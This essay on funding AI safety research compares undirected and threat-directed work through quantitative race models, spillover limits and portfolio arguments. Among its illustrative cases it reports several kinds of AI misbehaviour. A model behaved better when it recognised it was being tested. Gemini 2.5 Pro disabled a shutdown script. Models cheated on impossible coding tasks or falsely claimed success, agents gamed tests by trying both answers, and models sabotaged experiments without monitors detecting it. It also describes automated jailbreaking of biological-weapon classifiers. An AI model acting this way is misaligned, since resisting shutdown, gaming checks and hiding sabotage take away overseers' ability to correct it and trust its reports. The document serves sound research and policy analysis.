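The AI evidence consists of a few cases. One of the clearest comes from September 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested and chose the most ethical action in those cases.

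A team led by Jack Lindsey dealt with this by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers first look for a direction v in the network's internal space that corresponds to a concept. A common way is to take the average activity on texts that involve the concept and subtract the average on similar texts that don't. To weaken the concept, they run the model with

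steered activity = original activity − α × v

where α sets the strength. When Lindsey's team weakened the model's awareness of being tested, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

The 8% is not exact. Steering removed the awareness only partly, which may have left some misbehaviour hidden. Altering a network's activity can also disturb it in unintended ways, which would make the rate too high. Researchers can check for this by measuring how much misbehaviour results from steering with random vectors of the same size.

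The audit was threat-directed, but it relied on the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction. Researchers studying language had found this pattern more than ten years earlier in simple word models, where the step from "man" to "woman" is close to the step from "king" to "queen". The case shows that undirected findings can become part of a safety test, but given the delay, it doesn't show that new undirected research will do so quickly.

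Without steering, the team might have written more realistic tests that the model would not recognise as tests, which could have taken weeks or months. Saving a few weeks is a small gain compared with the earlier estimates, but a model's failures can become dangerous as soon as it is released. Help that arrives just before the release decision can be worth more than a much longer lead on a problem that is years away.

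Less than two months before the release, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer, although he works in the field and was optimistic about the long run. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had begun to flatter users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by ordinary analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to examine its internal activity. The Sonnet 4.5 audit partly answers Potts, who wanted a case in which interpretability had played a meaningful part.

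### Sparse autoencoders

Steering requires researchers to know which concept they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that tries to list the concepts in a model's internal activity without being told what they are. It learns a large dictionary of directions v₁, v₂ and so on, and describes the activity x at any moment as a mixture of a few of them. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

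|x − (f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …)|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Each f is zero or positive and gives the amount of one direction in the mixture. The squared term is the error in reconstructing x. The other term penalises the use of many directions at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. If the autoencoders had worked well enough, they could have made almost every other interpretability task easier, which would have meant a large m. The team and others in the field improved the trade-off between a small error and a short list of directions. But nobody knew how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful, so these improvements were little evidence of whether it would help anyone.

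The team learned more when it tried practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from the dictionary would work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove chosen knowledge from a model also went poorly. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering, despite years of effort. DeepMind's team concluded that the tool was useful but didn't justify the amount of work the field was putting into it.

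Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers had no particular target. Researchers have used them to discover that models internally represent whether they can recall facts about a given person or thing. They have also helped researchers uncover a model's hidden goal. OpenAI's team used one to find the "toxic persona" behind emergent misalignment. DeepMind's researchers came to see sparse autoencoders as a powerful way to discover unexpected things. When the target is already clear, they recommend collecting examples of it and studying those directly.

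This suggests that, in the model, sparse autoencoders contribute more to u than to m. They help little when a team already knows what it is looking for, but they may help an exploring team find a failure mode that nobody had named. A funder who judged them only by how much they sped up existing threat-directed projects would undervalue them.

The search aid can be negative. DeepMind's researchers think they progressed much more slowly in 2024 than they could have because they measured the wrong thing. Suppose researchers follow an attractive theory and spend a fifth of all threat-directed effort on work that finds nothing. This lowers d from 0.5 to 0.4 and reduces the chance of finding the failure mode in time by 5.1 percentage points, which is more than undirected research adds through its own discoveries in the base example.

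### When the help counts

Threat-directed teams have to know about a finding before it can help them. Often they don't, even when the work is public. For example, researchers on deep networks overlooked a decade of security research on fooling classifiers. Project Hindsight found that ideas passed from science to engineering largely through personal contact. Whether a result was used seemed to depend less on whether the scientist had an application in mind than on whether the scientists who had the knowledge and the engineers who needed it knew of each other. Secrecy can also keep findings from these teams. Nelson objected to patents on scientific findings because they let one owner decide who may build on them, and an AI company that keeps a finding about its models private has a similar power.

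A finding helps a team only if someone on the team can use it. In *Absorptive capacity*, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argue that a company's ability to recognise and apply valuable outside information depends largely on what it already knows about the subject. A team that tests chatbots by talking to them may get nothing from a theorem about learning rules, even if the theorem implies exactly which models the team should test. For such a team, hiring one person who understands the mathematics may increase m more than paying for another theorem. Teams also need a model's weights to use steering and sparse autoencoders, and many outside researchers can only send the model messages.

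The finding must also improve on simpler methods available to the team. DeepMind's researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. It did so in some runs even after they asked it to allow the shutdown. They began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction should take priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutting down took priority over everything else, it always complied. A detailed map of the network's internals could have led them to the same answer, but would have saved no time.

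These conditions can considerably reduce the gain calculated from an impressive result. Suppose a new method makes a team's search 50% faster than it would be with no special tools. A funder who set m at 0.5 would calculate a gain of 8.3 points. But suppose every team already has a simpler method that makes its search 25% faster, and d includes that speedup. The new method then adds only 20%, because 1.5/1.25 is 1.2. If half of the teams hear about it and half of those can use it, a quarter of the search goes 20% faster, so m is 0.05 and the gain is 1.1 points.

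### Measuring the search aid directly

Researchers could measure m for some tools by adapting the auditing game, in which one team secretly trains a model to have a hidden goal and other teams try to discover it. Organisers could give a new tool to a randomly chosen half of the investigating teams and compare how long the two groups take. If teams averaged ten hours with the tool and 11 without it, that would suggest that m is 0.1 for that task. Organisers should let the teams without the tool use the best simpler methods, so that the comparison measures what the tool adds to them.

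Small effects would be hard to detect. If each team has a constant chance of success per hour, as in the model, the organisers would need about 17 successful searches in each group to distinguish a doubled rate from no effect by two standard errors, and nearly 900 in each to distinguish a 10% increase. AI agents could play that many games, but a tool that helps an agent may be less useful to a person. A goal that researchers plant may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

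This works for tools but not for a theory whose first use is still years away. For such a theory, a funder can at least ask threat-directed teams which undirected findings they used in the past year, how old those findings were, and what the teams would have tried without them. If a team can name its alternative and say how long it would have taken, the funder can estimate the time gained, which isn't possible from a list of citations.

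## Correcting for faster capabilities and for research done by AI

Knowledge of how neural networks work helps anyone trying to change them, and most of those people are trying to make them more capable. If a research programme speeds up capability growth by a proportion s (the capability spillover), the danger date arrives at the rate c(1 + s) instead of c. The programme then finds failure modes sooner but leaves everyone less time to find them. AI systems are also taking over parts of research, which may change d, u and c during a single grant.

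### How much spillover the research can afford

With no repair lag, undirected research raises the chance of finding a failure mode in time if

(d + u)/(d + u + c(1 + s)) > d/(d + c)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves uc > dcs, which simplifies to

u/d > s

The chance of finding the failure mode first depends only on how fast the search is relative to capabilities growth. Undirected research speeds up the search by u/d and capabilities by s, so it raises that chance when u/d is greater than s. The rate c cancels, so the rule is the same for near and distant dangers. With the illustrative values d = 0.5 and u = 0.1, the search becomes 20% faster, so the research helps if it speeds up capabilities by less than 20%.

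A repair lag lowers the limit on s because faster capabilities leave less time for both search and repair, but an extra discovery doesn't speed up the repair. At c = 0.25, s must stay below about 10.6% with a one-year lag and about 7.2% with a two-year lag.

| Spillover s | Gain with no lag | Gain with a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 1% | 3.7 points | 2.8 points |
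| 5% | 2.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 1.9 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 0 points | −2.5 points |

A single grant changes both rates by a tiny amount, and for small changes the limit is approximately

s < (u/d) / (1 + (d + c)L)

At the base values with a one-year lag, a grant that speeds up the search by 1% breaks even if it also speeds up capabilities by 0.57%. If the research also helps threat-directed teams, the search aid m is added to u/d. With u = 0.1 and m = 0.1, the full programme breaks even at a spillover of 30% with no lag or about 15% with a one-year lag.

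These limits assume that the research helps with the failure mode in question, but spillover also brings forward the danger dates of failure modes it doesn't help with. Suppose s is 5%, the lag is one year, and undirected research finds some failure modes at the rate 0.1 and the rest not at all. It gains 1.6 points on each failure mode it can find and loses 1.5 on each of the others, so it has to help with nearly half of all failure modes to do more good than harm. If s is 1%, helping with a tenth of them is enough.

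### From induction heads to new architectures

The best-documented spillover began with a study by Anthropic researchers of how language models learn from the text in their input. The study described induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, the model can use them to predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears.

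Most language models find such matches with attention, which compares each piece of text with every earlier piece. The computation this takes grows with the square of the length of the text. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) proposed H3, a design that needs less computation. It is based on state space models, which carry information forward in a running summary. The team turned induction into a small test in which a network had to remember the symbol that came after a special marker. They trained two-layer networks on 5,000 examples, replacing attention with a different component each time. A test this small lets designers compare components before they train a large model.

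A second architecture, Hyena, was based on H3. Its developers wrote that their work would not have been possible without inspiration from research on how transformers (networks built around attention) work internally. A year after H3, *Mamba* (2023) also used an induction test, comparing its design with H3, Hyena and several kinds of attention.

This shows influence, but s depends on how much later the designs would have arrived without it. H3's developers also used a test of associative recall, in which a network learns which value goes with which key, and they might have reached the design with that test alone. An online essay, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, judged that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer. One reply added that no improvement credited to interpretability was known to have lasted as models grew, but warned against taking much comfort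 from this. Few new ideas of any origin survive at scale, so a short list of failures is weak evidence, and one success could matter a great deal.

Learning theory can advance capabilities more directly, because most of its practical uses so far help developers train stronger models for less money. But Simon and colleagues write that theory plays little part in everyday deep learning, which still relies on methods found by trial and error. If so, most theory adds little to capabilities today because few developers use it, but it would add more if the field succeeded.

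Some research on understanding networks, such as work on models designed to be easy to interpret, is unlikely to speed up capabilities. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability, reports that these models typically perform worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Developers therefore also have little reason to adopt them.

### The dispute over publishing

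Since H3 appeared, people have disagreed about whether safety researchers should publish what they learn about networks. In the comments on *should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one side argues that publishing should help interpretability much more than capabilities, because so few people study the insides of networks and so many work on capabilities.

Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capability researchers, all equally able. One more safety researcher speeds up the search for failure modes by 0.1%. Even if this person's findings were as useful to developers as a full-time capability researcher's work, capabilities would grow only 0.01% faster. Under the break-even rule with a one-year lag, the limit on this speedup is 0.057%, so the findings would have to be nearly six times as useful to developers as an ordinary capability researcher's work before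 they did net harm.

Critics answer that a few ideas from safety-minded researchers may have been worth far more than that. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It helped turn programs that continued a text into assistants that millions of people wanted to use. Others doubt that safety research made these capabilities arrive much sooner, since companies wanted obedient products and had good reason to develop something similar.

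A deeper objection in the same discussion is that safety and capabilities share "one tech tree". On this view, any tool good enough to align a powerful model would also show developers how to build a better one, and the only harmless tools explain too little to be of much use. Researchers could not separate the two, just as physicists could not have discovered the parts of quantum mechanics that lead to reactors without also discovering those that lead to bombs. If this is right, spillovers will not stay as small as they have been, because the findings that help safety most will also have the largest s.

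The objection applies especially to undirected research. In the replies to the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one commenter contrasted Anthropic's broad study of transformers, which the capability papers drew on, with a narrower project on how models represent values, which produced a way to steer the models. The commenter said that exploration in all directions mostly turns up capability improvements because they are easier to find. Another participant replied that ambitious exploration is more likely to help with problems nobody yet knows about. Both claims can be true, in which case undirected research has a larger spillover into capabilities and also finds failure modes that targeted projects miss.

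A funder should therefore count threat-directed research's own spillover against it before comparing it with undirected research. Suppose a threat-directed project and an undirected one each add 0.1 to the discovery rate, with spillovers of 1% and 5%. At the base values with a one-year lag, the threat-directed project gains 2.8 points and the undirected one gains 1.6. To make up the difference, the undirected project would have to find failure modes about 45% faster than the threat-directed one.

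Keeping results private also has drawbacks. A commenter in the publishing debate quoted the argument that interpretability tools, like cars and software libraries, improve through thousands of small changes by people who use them. The writer would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models. That is a spillover of about 10%. In the illustrative model with a one-year lag, this spillover would cancel nearly all the benefit of research with u = 0.1, so the trade is good only if the tools help more than that.

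Delaying the spread of research can be nearly as valuable as keeping it secret. With no repair lag, a spillover of 20% exactly cancels the base gain of 3.9 points. If the spillover takes two years to reach the people who build models, the gain is 3.2 points, because in most cases either the discovery or the danger has come by then. A group could get this benefit by announcing a failure mode at once and sharing the theory behind it only with safety teams for a while. Safety teams would need the theory immediately, since a two-year wait would eliminate most of the search aid.

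Funding can also draw people away from capabilities research. A university mathematician in the publishing debate pointed out that academics will publish something regardless, and that colleagues who now write capability papers might study interpretability if they found it interesting. A grant that moves someone from designing faster learning rules to studying how models fail could slow capabilities, which would make its spillover negative.

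### If AI makes research four times faster

Suppose AI makes both kinds of search and the growth of capabilities four times faster. With no repair lag, the gain stays at 3.9 points, because everything happens in the same order as before and the chance of finding a failure mode in time depends only on that order.

This symmetry breaks if the lag stays fixed. If building a defence still takes a year, capabilities grow as much in that year as they used to in four years, and the gain falls from 3.1 points to 1.4. If AI also cuts the lag to three months, the gain returns to 3.1.

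The results change more when AI speeds up only some of the work. In this table, the named rates are four times their base values and the others are unchanged.

| Four times faster | Gain with no lag | Gain with a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 points | 3.1 points |
| d, u and c | 3.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Only d | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| d and c | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Only c | 4.2 points | 1.5 points |
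| Only u | 11.6 points | 9.0 points |

If only threat-directed search becomes faster, it finds 89% of failure modes in time on its own (ignoring the lag), so undirected research can add little. The acceptable level of spillover from undirected research also falls. The ratio u/d drops from 20% to 5%, and with a one-year lag s must stay below about 1.5%. A funder who expects this kind of automation should be much stricter about undirected projects that could help developers train stronger models.

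The factor of four is illustrative, and a measured speed-up can't directly replace it. METR (2026) surveyed how people use AI at work and separated the time they save on tasks from the value they gain, defined by what they, their team or their managers would find valuable. A researcher who runs four times as many experiments may make far fewer than four times as many discoveries if the extra experiments are less promising.

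OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar gap. By mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own. Use of agents had grown since January in every kind of research work, most visibly in writing code, giving technical help and monitoring training runs. But high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck and computing power is limited.

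### Where automation is furthest along

AI has advanced furthest in research where a computer can score the result. The clearest comparison with people is in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's goal was to build a method that outperformed all the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. In October 2026 it announced that it had met the goal early. Its automated system attacked three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, using the same eight questions as the bounties. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question, and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

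For jailbreaks like these, d has probably more than quadrupled. An undirected project expected mainly to reveal more such jailbreaks now competes with a system that can finish the search in two days.

Broader behavioural audits are becoming automated too. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described agents that uncovered hidden goals in test models. It introduced Petri, whose AI agents create test situations for other models, in October, and Bloom, which generates sets of tests for a chosen trait, in December. In March 2026, it described a method that searches for categories of ordinary user requests that reliably make a model break character. Such tools can expose triggers nobody had thought of, but someone still has to specify what counts as bad behaviour.

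AI can also do part of the work of fixing failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents one known failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried them on small open models for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the best method reduced the problem on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on larger models.

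Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150.

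This shortens the part of the repair lag that comes after researchers can measure a failure. The agents needed three to five different tests of each failure to improve against. With only one, their results did not carry over to new tests. Moving a method into a commercial model takes further work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Within five days the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers who spent seven days tuning existing methods closed 23%. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

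Undirected research is also being automated, with less reliable results so far. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that takes a topic from a person, forms hypotheses about how a model works, tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods, and checks its own conclusions. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research with sparse autoencoders. The agents could design comparisons that ruled out false leads, but they often misread the measurements. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) explains that progress is hard to judge because such agents give open-ended answers that can differ between runs, and because often nobody knows the correct explanation.

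Mathematical learning theory may be an exception, because a computer can check a proof. AI will probably take over proving theorems about training well before it can reliably decide which theorems matter for a large model.

The order of automation therefore leaves undirected research little to add on failure modes that already have a name and a good test, because d is rising fast for them. It makes undirected research more useful for failure modes that nobody has thought to look for, because d is still close to zero and faster repair increases the value of an early finding. If only undirected research can find such a failure, at a rate of 0.1, it does so in time for a defence in 22.3% of cases with a one-year lag and 28.0% with a one-month lag.

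AI may also shorten the time between a basic finding and its first use. Chen and colleagues' agents begin by surveying earlier work and search the web before each new proposal, so a safety team could use a theorem without first hiring someone who understands it, though agents that work on capabilities can read the same theorem.

### Discounting today's work consistently

If AI will soon do research better and more cheaply, much of today's research is worth less, because it only brings forward what AI would find anyway. People often apply this argument to research they already doubt, a habit that the online essay *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* criticizes. For example, some people think research on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale, can wait for aligned AI. The essay points out that leading AI companies also plan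 to hand much of alignment research to AI, so the same discount should apply there. One reader replied that they already discounted alignment work for this reason.

To apply the same discount to both kinds of research in the model, suppose that in two years AI will immediately find every failure mode that remains undiscovered. Research done now then matters only for dangers that arrive within those two years. Assuming no repair lag, the gain from undirected research falls from 3.9 points to 1.9, and the gain from adding 0.1 to threat-directed search instead would fall by exactly the same amount. The discount therefore gives no reason to prefer one kind of research to the other, though it weakens the case for both compared with anything AI can't take over.

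Funders should apply different discounts to two kinds of research only if they expect AI to automate them at different times. A funder who turns down a theorist because AI will do theory by 2028 should not pay a person to hunt for jailbreaks that AI could find this week. Current evidence supports a heavier discount on threat-directed work with clear scores than on the search for failures nobody has named.

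The essay also gives three reasons for people to do some of the work now. They need practice to recognise good research and to provide examples for training AIs to do it. Early work shows how hard the problems are, and therefore whether companies should hold back certain systems altogether. And if each generation of AI helps align the next, early mistakes may carry through to all later generations.

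### What people need to know before they hand over

The last of these reasons means that some findings are needed before the danger date. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess whether the next is safe. They argue that the plan could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if no agent tries to deceive them.

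Their argument depends on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly. Two examples are deciding how much a test on a weak model reveals about a stronger one and combining pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake. Training agents on human approval makes their work look right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents built from the same weights may also repeat one another's errors, which makes ten agreeing studies much weaker evidence than they seem. In most sciences later experiments expose such mistakes, but here they may not be exposed until a dangerous model is released.

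Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These cases are fairly easy to catch, but a false conclusion about how a safety method will work in a future model would be much harder to spot.

One remedy they discuss is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the agents to behave equally well on tasks that people can't. This requires predicting how training generalises, a central question of learning theory. Undirected research on that question could therefore be worth doing before the handover, even if AI would answer it later, because an answer from agents whose training is in doubt would not show whether they can be trusted.

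Wen and colleagues are more hopeful. They think a general solution to training strong models with weak supervision would let AI move on to problems that nobody can score directly, and that the main job left for people is to design good tests. But their agents cheated in ways nobody on the team had predicted, including working out test answers by submitting both possibilities and seeing which scored higher.

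An earlier deadline makes the right finding more valuable but also more likely to come too late. Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. If the handover is six months away on average, c for these findings is 2, and with a one-year lag undirected research adds only 0.4 points. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the average wait for the handover is 15 months, c is 0.8 and the gain is 2.0 points. Either wait is a reason to fund researchers who already study how training generalises and could use more money immediately.

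Human research could still be useful after the handover as an independent check. In March 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers reported that models could spoil machine-learning experiments without simple AI monitors detecting it. People who reach their conclusions separately from an AI doing the research are less likely to share its mistakes. If a funder lets a team of human researchers close, rebuilding it may be slow and expensive.

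## Comparing undirected research as part of a portfolio

A safety funder making several grants can support both directed and undirected research, and people who recommend this often compare research to investment. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) wrote that AI safety is "too important to put all the eggs in one basket" and argued that different teams should work from different assumptions because nobody knows what advanced AI will look like.

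The advice to diversify can rest on three arguments that people often confuse. The first is diminishing returns, since each approach achieves less per dollar as it receives more money. The second is that teams looking for the same dangers may have the same blind spots. The third is risk aversion, which doesn't apply to a funder who only wants to prevent as much harm as possible on average.

### Diminishing returns

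Cotton-Barratt gave extra weight to AI that comes soon, partly because of diminishing returns. He also suggested separate efforts for early and late AI instead of a single strategy for both. Because his estimates for the two were fairly close, an unusually good project of one kind would often beat a typical project of the other.

Returns can diminish for two reasons, and only the second favours a mix. First, as research of any kind finds more failure modes in time, fewer remain for the next project to find. This affects both kinds of research equally, because the rates d and u add up in the race between discovery and danger. Second, extra money may raise d by less and less, perhaps because the best threat-directed researchers already have grants. A funder can avoid this by paying for undirected research instead, unless the best researchers in that area already have grants too.

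Very small fields can have increasing returns. A researcher working alone has no colleagues to catch mistakes or share tools, so five people working on one problem may achieve more than if each worked on a separate one. A funder with a small budget may therefore do better to concentrate it, even if the field as a whole should diversify.

### Dislike of risk

Suppose one project is certain to help researchers find two more failure modes in time. Another has a 50% chance of helping them find five more and otherwise achieves nothing, so it averages 2.5. If every failure mode found in time prevents the same harm, a funder who maximises expected benefit should put everything into the riskier project. Splitting the money evenly would give a steadier result but lower the average to 2.25. Someone investing their savings might accept a lower average for a steadier result, because losing half their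 savings would hurt more than gaining the same amount would help.

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2025 that he had moved from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" in the field to a "high chance of medium big deal". The higher chance doesn't by itself strengthen the case for funding. A 5% chance of finding 40 more failure modes and an 80% chance of finding 2.5 more both average two, so this funder would value them equally.

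When the first few successes do more good than later ones, the funder should value them more highly and take the average as before, with no separate allowance for risk.

Even a funder who doesn't mind risk has good reason to avoid shared blind spots. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, this happens once in ten times. Correlation therefore raises the average harm, although it would not change the average return on ten investments.

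### Shared blind spots

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out when a second search should use a different method. Let a be the chance that one method misses a given fault. Some faults are harder to find than others, so a varies. Two independent searches with this method both miss the fault with probability a², and over all faults

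average of a² = (average of a)² + variance of a

The variance makes the second search less useful than it would be if every fault were equally hard, because the faults left over from the first search tend to be the ones that this method is bad at finding. If the second search uses another method, which misses the fault with probability b, then

average of a × b = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

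The covariance is negative when each method tends to be good at finding what the other misses.

The team applied this to an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code by reading it and half to test it by running it. They planted eight faults in each of two programs. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. 94% of the testers missed one fault, compared with only 15% of the checkers, while 78% of the checkers and 19% of the testers missed another.

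| Searches | Share of faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| Two checkers | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| One checker and one tester | 18.9% |

Testing was the weaker method, since a single tester missed 48% of the faults and a single checker missed 43%. But adding a tester to one checker was more useful than adding a second checker. Similarly, a funder could have good reason to add undirected research to a threat-directed programme even if undirected research finds fewer failure modes.

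The benefit varied between the two programs. In one, the covariance was clearly negative, and replacing the second checker with a tester reduced the share of faults missed from 25.3% to 17.9%. In the other, the covariance was slightly positive, and the share fell only from 23.5% to 19.9%.

If two independent searches with one method work as well as two with another, one search with each works at least as well. If a and b are the two methods' chances of missing a given fault, the average of a × b across faults is at most halfway between the averages of a² and b², because (a − b)² can't be negative. But when one method is much weaker, mixing can do worse than using the better method twice. If one method has a 10% chance of missing each fault and the other has a 90% chance, two searches with the better method miss 1% of faults on average, while one search with each misses 9%.

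### An example with easy and hard failure modes

The race model can include failure modes that threat-directed research is bad at finding. Suppose threat-directed research finds 90% of failure modes at a rate of d = 1 and the other 10% at d = 0.05, and the capability rate c is 0.25. For every failure mode, a funder's next sum of money can either raise d by 10%, if spent on threat-directed research, or add u = 0.05, if spent on undirected research. These rates are illustrative.

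| | Easy failure modes | Hard failure modes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in time without the extra money | 80.0% | 16.7% | 73.7% |
| Gain from more threat-directed research | 1.5 points | 1.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Gain from undirected research | 0.8 points | 11.9 points | 1.9 points |

Threat-directed research does almost twice as well as undirected research on easy failure modes, but undirected research does better on average. About 63% of the benefit of undirected research comes from the 10% of failure modes that are hard.

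The result depends on how common hard failure modes are. Undirected research falls behind by 0.71 points on easy ones and leads by 10.54 points on hard ones, so the two options are equal when the share of hard failure modes is

0.71 / (0.71 + 10.54) = 6.3%

Undirected research is more valuable above that share. If the repair lag is the same for both kinds of research, it reduces every gain in the table by the same proportion and leaves the 6.3% unchanged.

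A funder who averaged the discovery rates first would wrongly choose threat-directed research. At the average d of 0.905, threat-directed research appears to gain 1.6 points and undirected research only 0.9, but averaging obscures the failure modes where extra research helps most.

By contrast, the funder can safely use the average share of hard failure modes. If the share is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, undirected research gains 1.0 points in one case and 2.8 in the other. The average is 1.9, the same as the gain at a 10% share. Threat-directed research gains about 1.5 points either way, so a funder who dislikes risk might prefer it here, though risk aversion can favor undirected research in other cases.

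In the example, even a risk-neutral funder would support both kinds of research. Suppose the funder makes several grants of this size, each adding the same amount to d or u as before. The first three grants do the most good in undirected research, where they gain 1.9, 1.5 and 1.3 points. By then the hard failure modes are less neglected, so the fourth grant does slightly more good in threat-directed research. A real division of money would depend on what each grant costs and achieves.

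### From earlier discovery to unique discovery

When undirected research finds a failure mode first, it gains an average of 1/d years, and the discovery has a c/(d + c) chance of being unique. In the table, u stays at 0.05 and c at 0.25 while threat-directed research becomes progressively slower.

| d | Average time gained when undirected research is first | Share that are unique discoveries | Gain from undirected research |
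|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 20% | 0.8 points |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 33% | 2.1 points |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 83% | 11.9 points |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 96% | 15.5 points |
| 0 | No limit | 100% | 16.7 points |

As d approaches zero, the time gained grows without limit, the share of unique discoveries approaches 100%, and the gain approaches u/(u + c). Finding a failure mode that nobody else would have found is therefore the limiting case of finding it sooner. A funder needs to estimate only how quickly others would find each failure mode, without deciding which of the two kinds of value undirected research has.

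Undirected research can still be valuable even if threat-directed research would find most failure modes anyway. In the example, threat-directed research alone finds 73.7% of failure modes in time and would eventually find them all, but most of the value of undirected research comes from the tenth that are hard to find.

### Testing the example

#### Undirected research may have the same blind spots

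If undirected research were also 20 times slower on hard failure modes, its average gain would fall to 0.8 points, about half that of threat-directed research. To do better than threat-directed research, it has to find hard failure modes at least 62% as fast as easy ones.

The history of adversarial examples gives some support to the idea that directed and undirected researchers have different blind spots. An undirected team was the first to publish this weakness in deep image networks, even though a security team already had a suitable attack. But both kinds of researchers now study many of the same models with the same tools. If a model misbehaves only after a phrase that nobody tries, being undirected doesn't make a team more likely to find the behaviour.

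An experiment like the one on railway software could measure the overlap. Organisers could plant many kinds of failure in test models and record which ones each kind of team misses. But they could only plant failures they had thought of, so the test would probably leave out some of the hardest ones.

#### Hard failure modes may do less harm

Undirected research loses its lead if a hard failure mode does less than about 61% as much harm as an easy one. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, as Littlewood and colleagues argue, a method that finds many minor faults may do little to make a program more reliable.

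Faults that testers rarely trigger may also do little harm, because users rarely trigger them either. If one request in a million triggers a fault, 10,000 randomly chosen tests have a 99% chance of missing it, but it also affects only one user request in a million.

A failure mode can be rare in testing but not in ordinary use when the two differ. An attacker can deliberately send a request that rarely appears in tests, and a deceptive model may behave well only on inputs it classifies as tests. Hard failure modes that are rare in tests but not in use therefore matter most to a safety funder. Evidence that a project helps with other obscure behaviour is much weaker support for funding it.

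#### Threat-directed teams can look for new dangers

The example spends the threat-directed money on more of the same work, but a funder could instead pay people to start from dangers that nobody is studying. If this money helped only with hard failure modes, it would have to raise their discovery rate by about 0.088 to match undirected research. That is nearly the 0.1 that the same amount adds for easy failure modes, where researchers know what to look for.

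This may still be possible, because some failure modes, such as emergent misalignment, are hard only until somebody asks the right question. Once such a failure mode has a name, d can rise very quickly. But nobody can write a call for proposals about a danger nobody has imagined, so this approach works best for neglected dangers that people can already describe.

Dung and Mai's comparison of safety techniques suggests which gaps would remain. They considered seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and training a strong model with a weaker one's judgements are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including early deception and emergent misalignment. They share these weaknesses largely because all three fit easily into the way companies already train models.

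Other techniques make up for some of these weaknesses. Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, could expose deception but might fail if the two systems worked together. Representation engineering, which finds and alters concepts inside a network much as steering does, avoids this problem but might miss a model that became deceptive early in training. Together they cover six of the seven conditions.

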